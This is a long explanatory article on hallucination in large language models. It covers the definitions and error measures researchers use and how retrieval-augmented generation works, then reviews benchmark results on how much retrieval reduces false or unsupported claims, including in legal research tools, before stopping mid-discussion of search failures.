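# Retrieval augmentation, continual learning and constrained decoding against hallucination: what they reduce and what they cannot remove

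## What hallucination is, and what it would mean to remove it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its answers can be fluent whether or not they are true. Hallucination usually means a fluent answer that is false or that lacks support in the source it should rest on. Three of the many remedies change different parts of the system. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Continual learning repeatedly updates the model's weights, the numbers set by training, with new information after the initial training. Constrained decoding blocks any piece of output that would break a given rule. Experiments can measure how much these methods reduce hallucination, but whether they could ever eliminate it depends partly on definitions, because researchers use both "hallucination" and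 "eliminate" in several senses.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a question comes in, the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The system picks one token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. It then repeats the computation on the longer text until it picks a stop token. The temperature $T$ sets how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, note that a higher temperature makes the system pick unlikely tokens more often, which raises the risk of hallucination.

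The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It measures how well the answer continues the text, not whether the answer is true. This mismatch begins in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to the next token in a huge body of writing. The model learns only from examples of fluent language, and no statement in them is labelled "true" or "false", as OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025).

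Learning to write fluently teaches a model some truths but not others. Spelling and grammar follow recurring patterns, so a model learns them well. Birthdays follow no pattern, but a model that has never seen a particular person's birthday still learns that a date comes after "was born on", and it will supply one. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of their colleagues, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and one answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", which has the form of a technical term but is wrong. They also prove that pretraining creates this pressure towards error even when the training text contains no falsehoods, so cleaner data would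 not fully solve the problem.

### Errors against the world and errors against a document

A factual error disagrees with the world, while a faithfulness error disagrees with, or goes beyond, the documents supplied to the model. Huang and colleagues build their taxonomy on a similar split. Under factuality they place contradictions of known facts (Thomas Edison invented the telephone) and fabrications that no source can verify (the construction of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed). Besides answers that contradict the supplied text, their faithfulness category includes answers that ignore the user's instruction and answers that contradict themselves, as when a model reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. Earlier research on text generation worked mainly with faithfulness, and separated intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with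 the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute.

An answer can be faithful to its source but false, or true but unsupported by its source. Suppose a pump manufacturer has raised its warranty from two years to three, and its support system retrieves the old manual. The answer "two years" is faithful to the manual but false. Now suppose a user asks for a summary of a paragraph that traces the Nile from the Great Lakes region of central Africa to the Mediterranean. If the summary adds that the river flows through Cairo, the addition is true, but nothing in the paragraph supports it. Someone checking facts would reject only the warranty answer, while someone comparing answers with their sources would reject only the Cairo addition.

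Researchers have not settled on one of these meanings. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. It found that 35% of the papers define hallucination as a confident error, 40% as any factual error regardless of confidence, 21% as output unfaithful to a supplied source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. It also surveyed 24 researchers who had first-authored such papers. Of these, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. Other definitions are broader still. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses the word for factual errors, logical contradictions and ungrounded fabrications.

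Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. To classify a wrong answer, they ask the question again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model could access the fact but failed to use it. If every variant fails and no answer expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. If every variant fails but at least one produces an "I don't know" or a hedge, they classify the question as expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination.

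They applied the test to two fairly small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and short factual questions without any documents. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the instructions also allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Part of that shift comes from giving each question a single label. A question stops counting as a confabulation as soon as one variant draws an admission of doubt, even if a user who asked it in the original wording would still get a confident falsehood. But the size of the shift shows how much a reported hallucination rate can depend on the choice of definition and prompt.

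### Measures of error

An error rate also depends on which questions are asked. A bounded domain is a set of questions whose answers someone could in principle list or look up, such as questions about one company's product codes. Open-ended queries can be on any subject and of any length. Testers can check every question in a small bounded domain, but they can only sample open-ended queries, so the measured error rate depends on how they choose the sample.

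Then there are the questions that a system declines. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for example with "I don't know". If a system answers $c$ questions correctly, answers $w$ wrongly and abstains on $a$, out of $N = c + w + a$ in total, the measures are:

- error rate over all questions: $w/N$
- error rate over answered questions: $w/(c+w)$
- abstention rate: $a/N$
- coverage, the share of questions that the system answers: $(c+w)/N$

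The error rate over all questions equals the error rate over answered questions multiplied by coverage. A system can therefore lower it just by answering less. Take 100 invented questions and two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 63 / 27 / 10 | 26 / 14 / 60 |
| Coverage | 90% | 40% |
| Abstention rate | 10% | 60% |
| Error rate over all questions | 27% | 14% |
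| Error rate over answered questions | 30% | 35% |

Over all questions, System B gives about half as many false answers as System A. But it leaves most of its users without an answer, and the answers it does give are more likely to be false than A's.

The same choice affects real comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. If only answered questions count, the error rates are about 76% and 54%, a much smaller gap. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of people, places and other entities, includes two models that had the same share of correct responses, 38.8%, but hallucination rates of 30% and 58.7%, because one abstained more often than the other.

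A reported "hallucination rate" may use an unusual denominator. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 questions to models that had no documents or search tools. They define the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer. On this measure, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. These figures imply about 22 wrong answers and 16 correct ones per 100 questions, so the model was wrong more often than right when it answered. Their headline index, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, has a different weakness. They acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 tested.

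An error rate thus means little unless coverage is reported with it. One measure included in *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, combines the two by setting a minimum accuracy and finding the largest share of questions a system can answer, starting with its most confident answers, without falling below that minimum.

### The claim that no remedy is complete

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims that retrieval-augmented generation, continual learning and constraint-based decoding "can *reduce* hallucination in specific domains but cannot *eliminate* it universally".

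Each remedy acts at a different place in the softmax formula. RAG changes the text the model reads but not the weights. Continual learning changes the weights that compute the scores, sometimes by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers train while the original ones stay fixed. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before the system picks the next token, and leaves the input and the weights unchanged.

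Mohsin and colleagues describe two of the methods more generously than this. They call retrieval "oracle access". In the theory of computation, an oracle is a device that returns correct answers to a class of questions without computing them, but a real store returns whatever its owners put into it, including old manuals. They call continual learning "adaptive capacity expansion". Capacity is the amount of information the weights can hold, but engineers can also update a model without making it larger.

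The sentence's only citation is to a 2024 applied study by Béchard and Ayala. An applied study can support the claim that a remedy reduces hallucination in a specific domain, but not a claim about what every possible system will fail to do. The claim about every possible system has to rest on the theorems earlier in the same section of the paper, from which Mohsin and colleagues conclude that no computable model (one whose answers some program could work out in finite time) can be correct on all open-ended queries. The argument also needs the premise that a model with a document store, updated weights or an output filter is still the kind of system the theorems describe.

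### Four meanings of "eliminate"

Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer to a question $x$, and $h(x)$ the system's answer. In the proofs, $f$ is called the ground-truth function. Eliminating hallucination could mean any of the following.

1. No error on any possible input: $h(x) = f(x)$ for every question that anyone could ever pose. A single counterexample refutes this, however obscure it is.
2. No error within a bounded domain: $h(x) = f(x)$ for every question on a given list. If the list is short enough, testers can check all of it.
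3. Error probability below a chosen level: $\Pr[h(x) \text{ is wrong}] \le \varepsilon$ when questions arrive as they do in actual use. A large enough sample can support this, but only for that mix of questions.
4. No statement unsupported by the source: everything in the answer follows from the documents supplied. Whether the documents are right does not enter into it.

A system that was right on every possible input would also be right within any bounded domain, and its error probability would be zero. But a system with either of these weaker properties may still be wrong on some inputs. A lookup table can be free of error on a company's product codes and useless for anything else. A system can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still err less than once in a million uses if people hardly ever ask those questions. An answer can also be fully supported by its source and still be false,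 as in the pump warranty example.

Mohsin and colleagues use more than one of these meanings. In their theorems, a model hallucinates if it disagrees with the ground truth on even one input. Later they define hallucination risk as the probability of a factually incorrect output on a random query, which fits the third meaning. The word "universally" in their claim fits the first. They grant that the remedies reduce hallucination in specific domains, and leave open whether a system could eliminate it in one.

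Mohsin and colleagues also treat abstention differently from OpenAI. OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. In the proofs of Mohsin and colleagues, any output that differs from $f(x)$ counts as a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one whenever $f(x)$ is a definite answer. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because OpenAI's statement is about false assertions, while the proofs also count a failure to give the right answer.

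## How retrieval works and how much error it removes

Retrieval lowers factual error only when the store contains the answer, the search finds it, and the model uses it. Retrieval removes most errors in some tests and almost none in others, and much of the difference depends on how much the model had already learned in training.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose the pump manufacturer from the previous section has two documents about its P-40 pump in its store. The current warranty page gives three years from delivery, and an outdated manual gives two years from purchase. A customer asks how long the warranty lasts and when it starts.

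Software prepares the store before any question arrives, first splitting each document into passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. Short passages let the system give the model one paragraph instead of a whole manual, but a cut in the wrong place can separate a warranty clause from the heading that names the product.

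An encoder, which is a separate neural network, then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. When the customer asks a question, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The system scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors, which means it multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Training has adjusted the encoders so that a question scores highly with a passage that answers it, even if the two share few words. Comparing the question with 21 million vectors one at a time would be slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an index that finds the highest scores approximately but much faster.

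An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their encoders with BM25, the share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, where the system checks claims that mostly concern named people and things, BM25 did slightly better than the encoders. Word matching is useful in a store full of product codes, because a customer who types "P-40" wants that exact code and not the similar P-45. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes an early question-answering system that combined the two methods.

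The system can now re-rank its shortlist. The encoder processed each passage before the question existed, so the passage's vector cannot reflect what this customer wants to know. A re-ranker reads the question and a passage together, which is more accurate but far too slow for millions of passages, so engineers apply it only to the shortlist. A table of contents that lists "P-40 warranty", for example, closely resembles the question but does not answer it. *From Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) to Agentic Deep Research*, a tutorial by Dong, Sharma and colleagues based on some 2,000 papers, reports that the relevance of retrieved passages correlates only weakly with the quality of the final answer, and that what matters is how informative they are. The tutorial also includes two stages before the search, one to determine whether the question needs a search and one to rewrite the question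 into a better query.

Finally, the system places the best passages in the model's input with the question and, usually, an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model then generates its answer as usual, except that the "text so far" in the softmax formula now includes the passages. The customer can use the citations to check the answer. But the model generates citations in the same way as any other text, so it can cite a real document for a claim that the document does not support.

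### The sum over passages

Lewis and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as one probability. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ a passage and $y$ an answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Then

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

The first factor, $p_\eta(z \mid x)$, is the passage's weight, computed by applying a softmax to the dot products. The product after it is the probability that the model gives the answer when it reads the question with that one passage. The system multiplies the two for each of the $k$ highest-scoring passages and adds the results. The sum is approximate because it leaves out all other passages in the store.

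Suppose that the search returns only the warranty page, with a score of 5.0, and the old manual, with a score of 4.2. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.69 and 0.31. The answer has two parts, the length of the warranty and its starting point. Suppose also that, for each part, the model gives a probability of 0.95 to the version in the passage it is reading and 0.05 to the other version. The probability of the correct answer, three years from delivery, is then

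$$0.69 \times (0.95 \times 0.95) + 0.31 \times (0.05 \times 0.05) \approx 0.62$$

Lewis and colleagues called this version RAG-Sequence, because each passage has to account for the whole answer. They also tested RAG-Token, which adds up the passages separately at every token and then multiplies the sums. Treating each part of the warranty answer as a single token, the two versions give:

| Answer | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
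|---|---|---|
| Three years from delivery (correct) | 62% | 45% |
| Two years from purchase (old manual) | 28% | 11% |
| Three years from purchase (in neither document) | 5% | 22% |
| Two years from delivery (in neither document) | 5% | 22% |

RAG-Token can take the length from one document and the starting point from the other, so it assigns 44% of the probability to answers that appear in neither. Combining documents this way helps when an answer needs several passages. RAG-Token drew on one passage for *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms* when generating a quiz clue about Hemingway.

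Removing the old manual from the store would raise the probability of the correct answer to about 90% in both versions, with no change to the model.

Most current systems have dropped the explicit sum. They put all the retrieved passages into one input and generate a single answer from it. There is no formula for how much weight each passage receives, and the model has to resolve the conflict between the warranty page and the manual while generating the answer.

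### When the model runs the search

The pipeline described so far searches once, before the model writes anything. Suppose the customer asks instead whether the P-40 her plant ordered in 2023 is still under warranty. The warranty page shows that the period runs from delivery, so the answer also depends on a delivery record. Her question doesn't mention delivery, so a single search would probably miss that record.

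In agentic RAG, the model can issue searches while it works on an answer. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the process as a loop. A working memory $M_t$ starts with the user's question. At each step $t$, the model uses the memory to choose an action: search with a query it writes, reason, use another tool, or stop. The system adds the resulting passage or conclusion to $M_t$ to form $M_{t+1}$. When the model stops or reaches a fixed step limit, it writes the answer from the memory. For the plant's pump, it could find the warranty page, then search for the delivery date, then compare the two with today's date.

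Searching in a loop lets the system recover from a poor first query, which a one-pass pipeline cannot do. Products such as Gemini Deep Research, OpenAI Deep Research and Claude Research extend the loop to investigations that run for minutes to hours, according to Dong and colleagues. However, a wrong conclusion from an early round can stay in the memory and steer later searches. A model may also answer without searching, so in tests of current models "with search" often means that the model could search, not that it did so for every claim.

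### Early results

The first tests used small models that stored little factual knowledge, and the gains were large. Lewis and colleagues asked people to compare quiz clues from RAG with clues from BART, the 400-million-parameter language model inside RAG, running without retrieval. The raters found RAG more factual in 42.7% of 452 pairs and BART more factual in 7.1%.

Shuster, Poff and colleagues then tested the method on chatbots in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021). They trained versions of BART on conversations in which one of the two speakers could consult Wikipedia, and had each version reply in conversations about topics absent from the training conversations. Researchers from their own laboratory rated 100 responses per version. A response counted as a hallucination if any part was factually incorrect, so the study measured factual error rather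 than faithfulness to the retrieved passages.

| Version of BART | Passages | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | none | 68.2% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 7.9% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 25 | 19.8% |

In one conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART without retrieval wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. The versions with retrieval gave 1977, the correct year.

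RAG-Token made more errors than RAG-Sequence, which would make sense if it sometimes mixes facts from different passages. But Fusion-in-Decoder, which also draws on all the passages at once as it writes, had the lowest error rate, so combining passages is not harmful in itself. Increasing the number of passages from five to 25 more than doubled Fusion-in-Decoder's error rate.

With 100 responses per version, the difference between 7.9% and 9.6% could easily be chance, but the drop from 68.2% is too large for that. The raters saw a retrieved passage next to each response from a retrieval model, so they could presumably tell which responses used retrieval. That may have made the gap look somewhat larger, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. The figures are a poor guide to current systems mainly because the baseline model, BART, is tiny by today's standards and got two thirds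 of its responses wrong, so retrieval had many errors to correct.

### Current models with search on and off

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two much stronger models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with and without web search. The questions covered medical guidelines, research papers, law and programming. A typical medical question was what role protein kinase inhibitors play in cancer treatment according to authoritative guidelines. Another language model asked a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation had three turns. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

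An automated judge, built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, extracted individual claims from the answers, looked up the cited sources and read their full text where it could. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support the claim. For programming it marked a whole response as hallucinated if the code installed, imported or called something that does not exist. The results, in percent, were:

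| | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Legal questions | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search cut the average hallucination rate by about 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking and by half for Opus 4.5. On medical guidelines, it removed about a third of GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinations and two thirds of Opus 4.5's. The rate rose with search in two cases, by at most about three percentage points. Differences of that size could be due to chance, since each condition had at most 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming responses.

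These rates count a true claim as a hallucination if its source is wrong, and a model without search has to cite from memory. An 85.6% rate on medical guidelines therefore does not mean that 85.6% of the medical claims were false. Search lowers the rates partly by giving the model real sources to cite. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell with search from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

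Getting the content right was harder, even with search. The cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims on research questions and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from their search results. A model might therefore find a paper but cite a part it had not read. GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers and Opus 4.5 more encyclopedia-type pages, which may explain some of the gap.

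The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand, all from research questions. The judge agreed with them on 87.9% of decisions about content, and they agreed with each other on 92.5%. Errors at this rate could shift any single figure in the table by several points, but they could not account for the whole fall from 85.6% to 29.2%.

Models with search do much better on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search on SimpleQA, which leaves little room for improvement because about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong. They do not give a score for the same model without search, so we cannot tell how much of the accuracy comes from retrieval. Still, a good model with a search engine can answer nearly all questions whose answer is one fact on one page. HalluHard questions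 require long answers that combine many such facts with details from deep inside documents, and a later model in the same series still had a hallucination rate of 38.2% on them with search.

Developers' own figures have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports the share of incorrect claims on questions from real use, but only with browsing on:

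| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. All four models could browse, yet o3 made nearly three times as many incorrect claims as gpt-5-thinking. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the model that reads the documents, not only on access to them. The card's chart cannot show how much browsing itself affected the error rate.

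Even when retrieval succeeds, the rate of unsupported claims depends on the model that reads the retrieved text. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about financial documents and excluded every case in which retrieval had failed. The share of claims that the documents did not support ranged from 0.08% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.0% for Mistral 3, compared with about 2.8% for people. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 76.6% accurate, below Mistral 3's 81.3%. A model can make almost no unsupported claims and still miss part of the question or take the wrong figure from the right report. Kimi K2.6 had an unsupported-claim rate of 0.13% and the third-highest accuracy, so a model can do well on both measures.

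### Searching trusted sources first

The web contains a lot of bad information, and one response is to search better sources first. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, built a pipeline around the small model Llama 3.1 8B that works in four phases:

1. The model answers from memory. The pipeline splits the answer into separate claims and scores how reliable they seem. If the score is high enough, the user gets this answer and no search takes place.
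2. Otherwise the pipeline identifies the subject of the question and searches trusted sources for that subject, such as medical or legal databases.
3. A filter removes irrelevant passages. If nothing remains, the pipeline searches the general web.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining passages, and the pipeline checks each claim against them. If too few claims have support, it tries the general web, and if that fails too, it apologises and gives no answer.

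Haque and colleagues ran 650 questions from five benchmarks through the pipeline and through the same model without retrieval. A different model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, picked the better answer in each pair or marked a tie.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | Pipeline preferred | Unaided model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA | who held a post between two dates | 83.7% | 4.7% |
| MMLU Global Facts | exact statistics | 78.0% | 6.0% |
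| FreshQA | current events, some with false premises | 64.7% | 10.7% |
| TruthfulQA | common myths | 54.7% | 8.0% |
| HaluEval | general knowledge | 50.0% | 20.0% |

These are preferences, not error rates. The judge could prefer an answer because it was more detailed, and a tie could mean two right answers or two wrong ones. Haque and colleagues report a hallucination rate for the pipeline, defined as the share of claims that the retrieved passages don't support. It ranged from about 14% to 33% on questions that received a factual answer. They don't report this rate for the unaided model, so the study cannot show how much hallucination the pipeline removed. The TimeQA result covers only 86 of the 150 questions because the pipeline reached the search service's usage limit before it could process the other 64.

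The pipeline lost 65 comparisons, and Haque and colleagues sorted the reasons into six overlapping groups. The largest group, with about 30 cases, contains questions the model could already answer well from memory, where the search added nothing useful. In about 14 cases the pipeline accepted a false premise. When asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, it found pages about his 2022 win and confirmed a second title, although that was his first. The claim check in the fourth phase is a weak defence against this because sources can fully support every statement about the 2022 final even when the question's premise is false.

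In about 12 cases the pipeline gave a correct denial, but one so long that the judge preferred the unaided model's plain "no". In about nine, a side topic in a retrieved page misdirected the answer. In the rest, the pipeline used figures from a different year or in different units (about five) or misread a table (about four). Haque and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the model's small size, and a larger model would probably misread fewer tables.

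On FreshQA, 116 of the 150 answers were counted as correct denials, but only 39% of the questions, about 58, were reported to have false or unresolved premises. Some of the other denials may have been refusals to answer valid questions. If so, the pipeline avoided some errors on current events by answering fewer questions.

### Why rare, recent and local facts gain most

Retrieval can only correct an answer that the model would otherwise get wrong. Let $m$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory. With retrieval, let $s$ be the chance that the search puts a passage with the answer into the input, $u$ the chance that the model answers correctly when it has such a passage, and $b$ the chance that it answers correctly when it does not. The gain in accuracy is then

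$$s \cdot u + (1-s) \cdot b - m$$

How much retrieval helps depends partly on how well the model already knows the facts. Suppose a search finds a good passage 90% of the time, and the model answers correctly from a good passage 95% of the time. For well-known facts, if the model is right 95% of the time from memory and 90% of the time when a failed search gives it irrelevant passages, retrieval lowers its accuracy slightly, from 95% to 94.5%. For obscure facts, if those two figures are 20% and 10%, retrieval raises its accuracy from 20% to 86.5%.

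In practice, $b$ can be low. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly 11.8% of the time, using knowledge stored in its parameters.

The results above fit this account. The pipeline of Haque and colleagues did best on exact dates and statistics and worst on general knowledge. Shuster and colleagues measured how much a chatbot's words overlapped with the Wikipedia text that a human speaker had used. Retrieval increased the overlap by 70% on topics from the training conversations and by 85% on new ones. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family have hallucination rates of around 1% without browsing on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics, so retrieval has almost nothing to correct there.

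Models also tend to guess at rare facts. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models often abstained on the invented items but struggled with the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data usually contained some trace of an obscure paper, enough for a model to attempt an answer but not enough to get it right. If the paper is retrieved, the model can answer from its text instead of guessing.

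A model can't recall events that happened after its training. Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing the text a model retrieves from would update its answers, using 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with a copy of Wikipedia from each date. With the 2016 copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the dates didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Replacing the copy updated the answers without further training, but this also means that an outdated copy produces outdated answers.

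Local facts, such as a company's product codes, may never have appeared in any training text, so $m$ is close to zero. They also tend to form a bounded domain, which makes the other terms in the formula easier to improve. The manufacturer can check that its store has a passage for every product, which raises $s$. It can delete the old manual when the warranty changes, which raises $u$ because the model no longer has to choose between two versions. If a customer asks about a code that is not in the store, the system can reasonably answer that no such product exists, whereas a failed search of the open web is only weak evidence that something doesn't exist.

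How much each of these advantages helps is still unclear. Haque and colleagues do not report separate results for trusted sources and the general web, so we cannot tell from their study whether the better sources or the search itself made the difference. The manufacturer can at least measure the result on its own products by asking about every one after each change to the document store, and can correct the documents wherever an answer is wrong.

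## Which errors survive retrieval

A system with retrieval can still give a false answer for several reasons. The store may lack the answer or hold a false one. The search may miss the right passage, or return one that is on topic but doesn't answer the question. The model may ignore or misread a good passage, and if it searches repeatedly, an early mistake can cause errors in later rounds. Each cause needs a different fix, so it matters how many errors each one causes.

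### A formula for the remaining error

Let

- $a$ be the chance that the store holds the answer,
- $r$ the chance that the search finds it if it is there,
- $u$ the chance that the model uses it correctly once found,
- $b$ the chance that the model abstains when the search has not found the answer,
- $g$ the chance that the model is wrong if it answers anyway.

The error rate over all questions is then

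$$\text{Error} = a \cdot r \cdot (1-u) + (1 - a \cdot r)(1-b) \cdot g$$

The first term covers errors where the model misuses a good passage, and the second covers wrong guesses. (The product $a \cdot r$ is what the previous section called $s$, but $b$ has a new meaning here.) With invented values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97, 0.5 and 0.6 for a bounded domain such as the pump manufacturer's products, the error is 0.0257 + 0.0435, or about 6.9%. The store will hold far fewer of the answers to open-ended queries. If $a$ falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the error rises to 17.9%, and wrong guesses make up more than 90% of it.

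The formula has no term for false documents, so a model that repeats the old two-year warranty counts as having used its passage correctly. It also counts abstaining despite a good passage as a wrong answer. Finally, it holds $b$ and $g$ fixed, although both depend on what the search returns when it misses the answer.

Longer answers are generally more likely to contain an error because they make more claims. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with twenty has a 33% chance.

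### Missing and outdated documents

Legal research companies have made some of the boldest claims about retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations to nearly zero. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims by putting 202 questions to three of the companies' tools in spring 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not select them based on the tools' errors. Some questions came from bar exams, some had answers that depended on the court or the date, some contained a false premise, and some asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

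The researchers graded every response by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. A response counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. Another grader, using only the written criteria, reached the same verdict on 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
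|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Westlaw's tool, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate of the three. It also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

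Ask Practical Law AI searches too narrow a store, which holds only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so $a$ is low. Its overall hallucination rate was still no higher than that of Lexis+ AI, because it often declined to answer. When it did give a full answer, that answer was about twice as likely to be wrong as one from Lexis+ AI. Some legal questions are so new that no court has settled them, and for these $a$ is zero however large the store.

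Outdated documents cause a different kind of error. Lexis+ AI described a California decision on vehicle searches, *In re Arturo D.*, as good law and cited as support the later case that overturned it. In another response, it presented a Missouri ban on sleeping on state-owned land as current law, citing the decision that had struck the ban down.

A pump manufacturer can delete its old manual, but a legal database has to keep overruled cases because lawyers still need to read them. The system therefore has to determine which case still applies, and text similarity is little help because an overruled case may match the question better than the case that replaced it.

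Even a few false documents can noticeably raise the error rate. Suppose that in the bounded example, the search returns an outdated page instead of a correct one for 2% of all questions, and the model follows it as reliably as it follows correct pages. The error rate then rises from 6.9% to about 8.8%.

Hiding outdated sources can make errors harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled decision without citing the decision. They suspect that the software adds citations after the text is complete and leaves out any case with a warning flag. If so, it omits the references a lawyer would need to check the claims most likely to be false.

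These figures are for products from 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a new version of its tool. But when Fan and colleagues tested stronger models in 2026 with web search on, about a third of the models' legal claims still lacked support.

### Searches that miss the right passage

When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. A better encoder might avoid this mistake, but search with one vector per passage also has a limit that training cannot remove.

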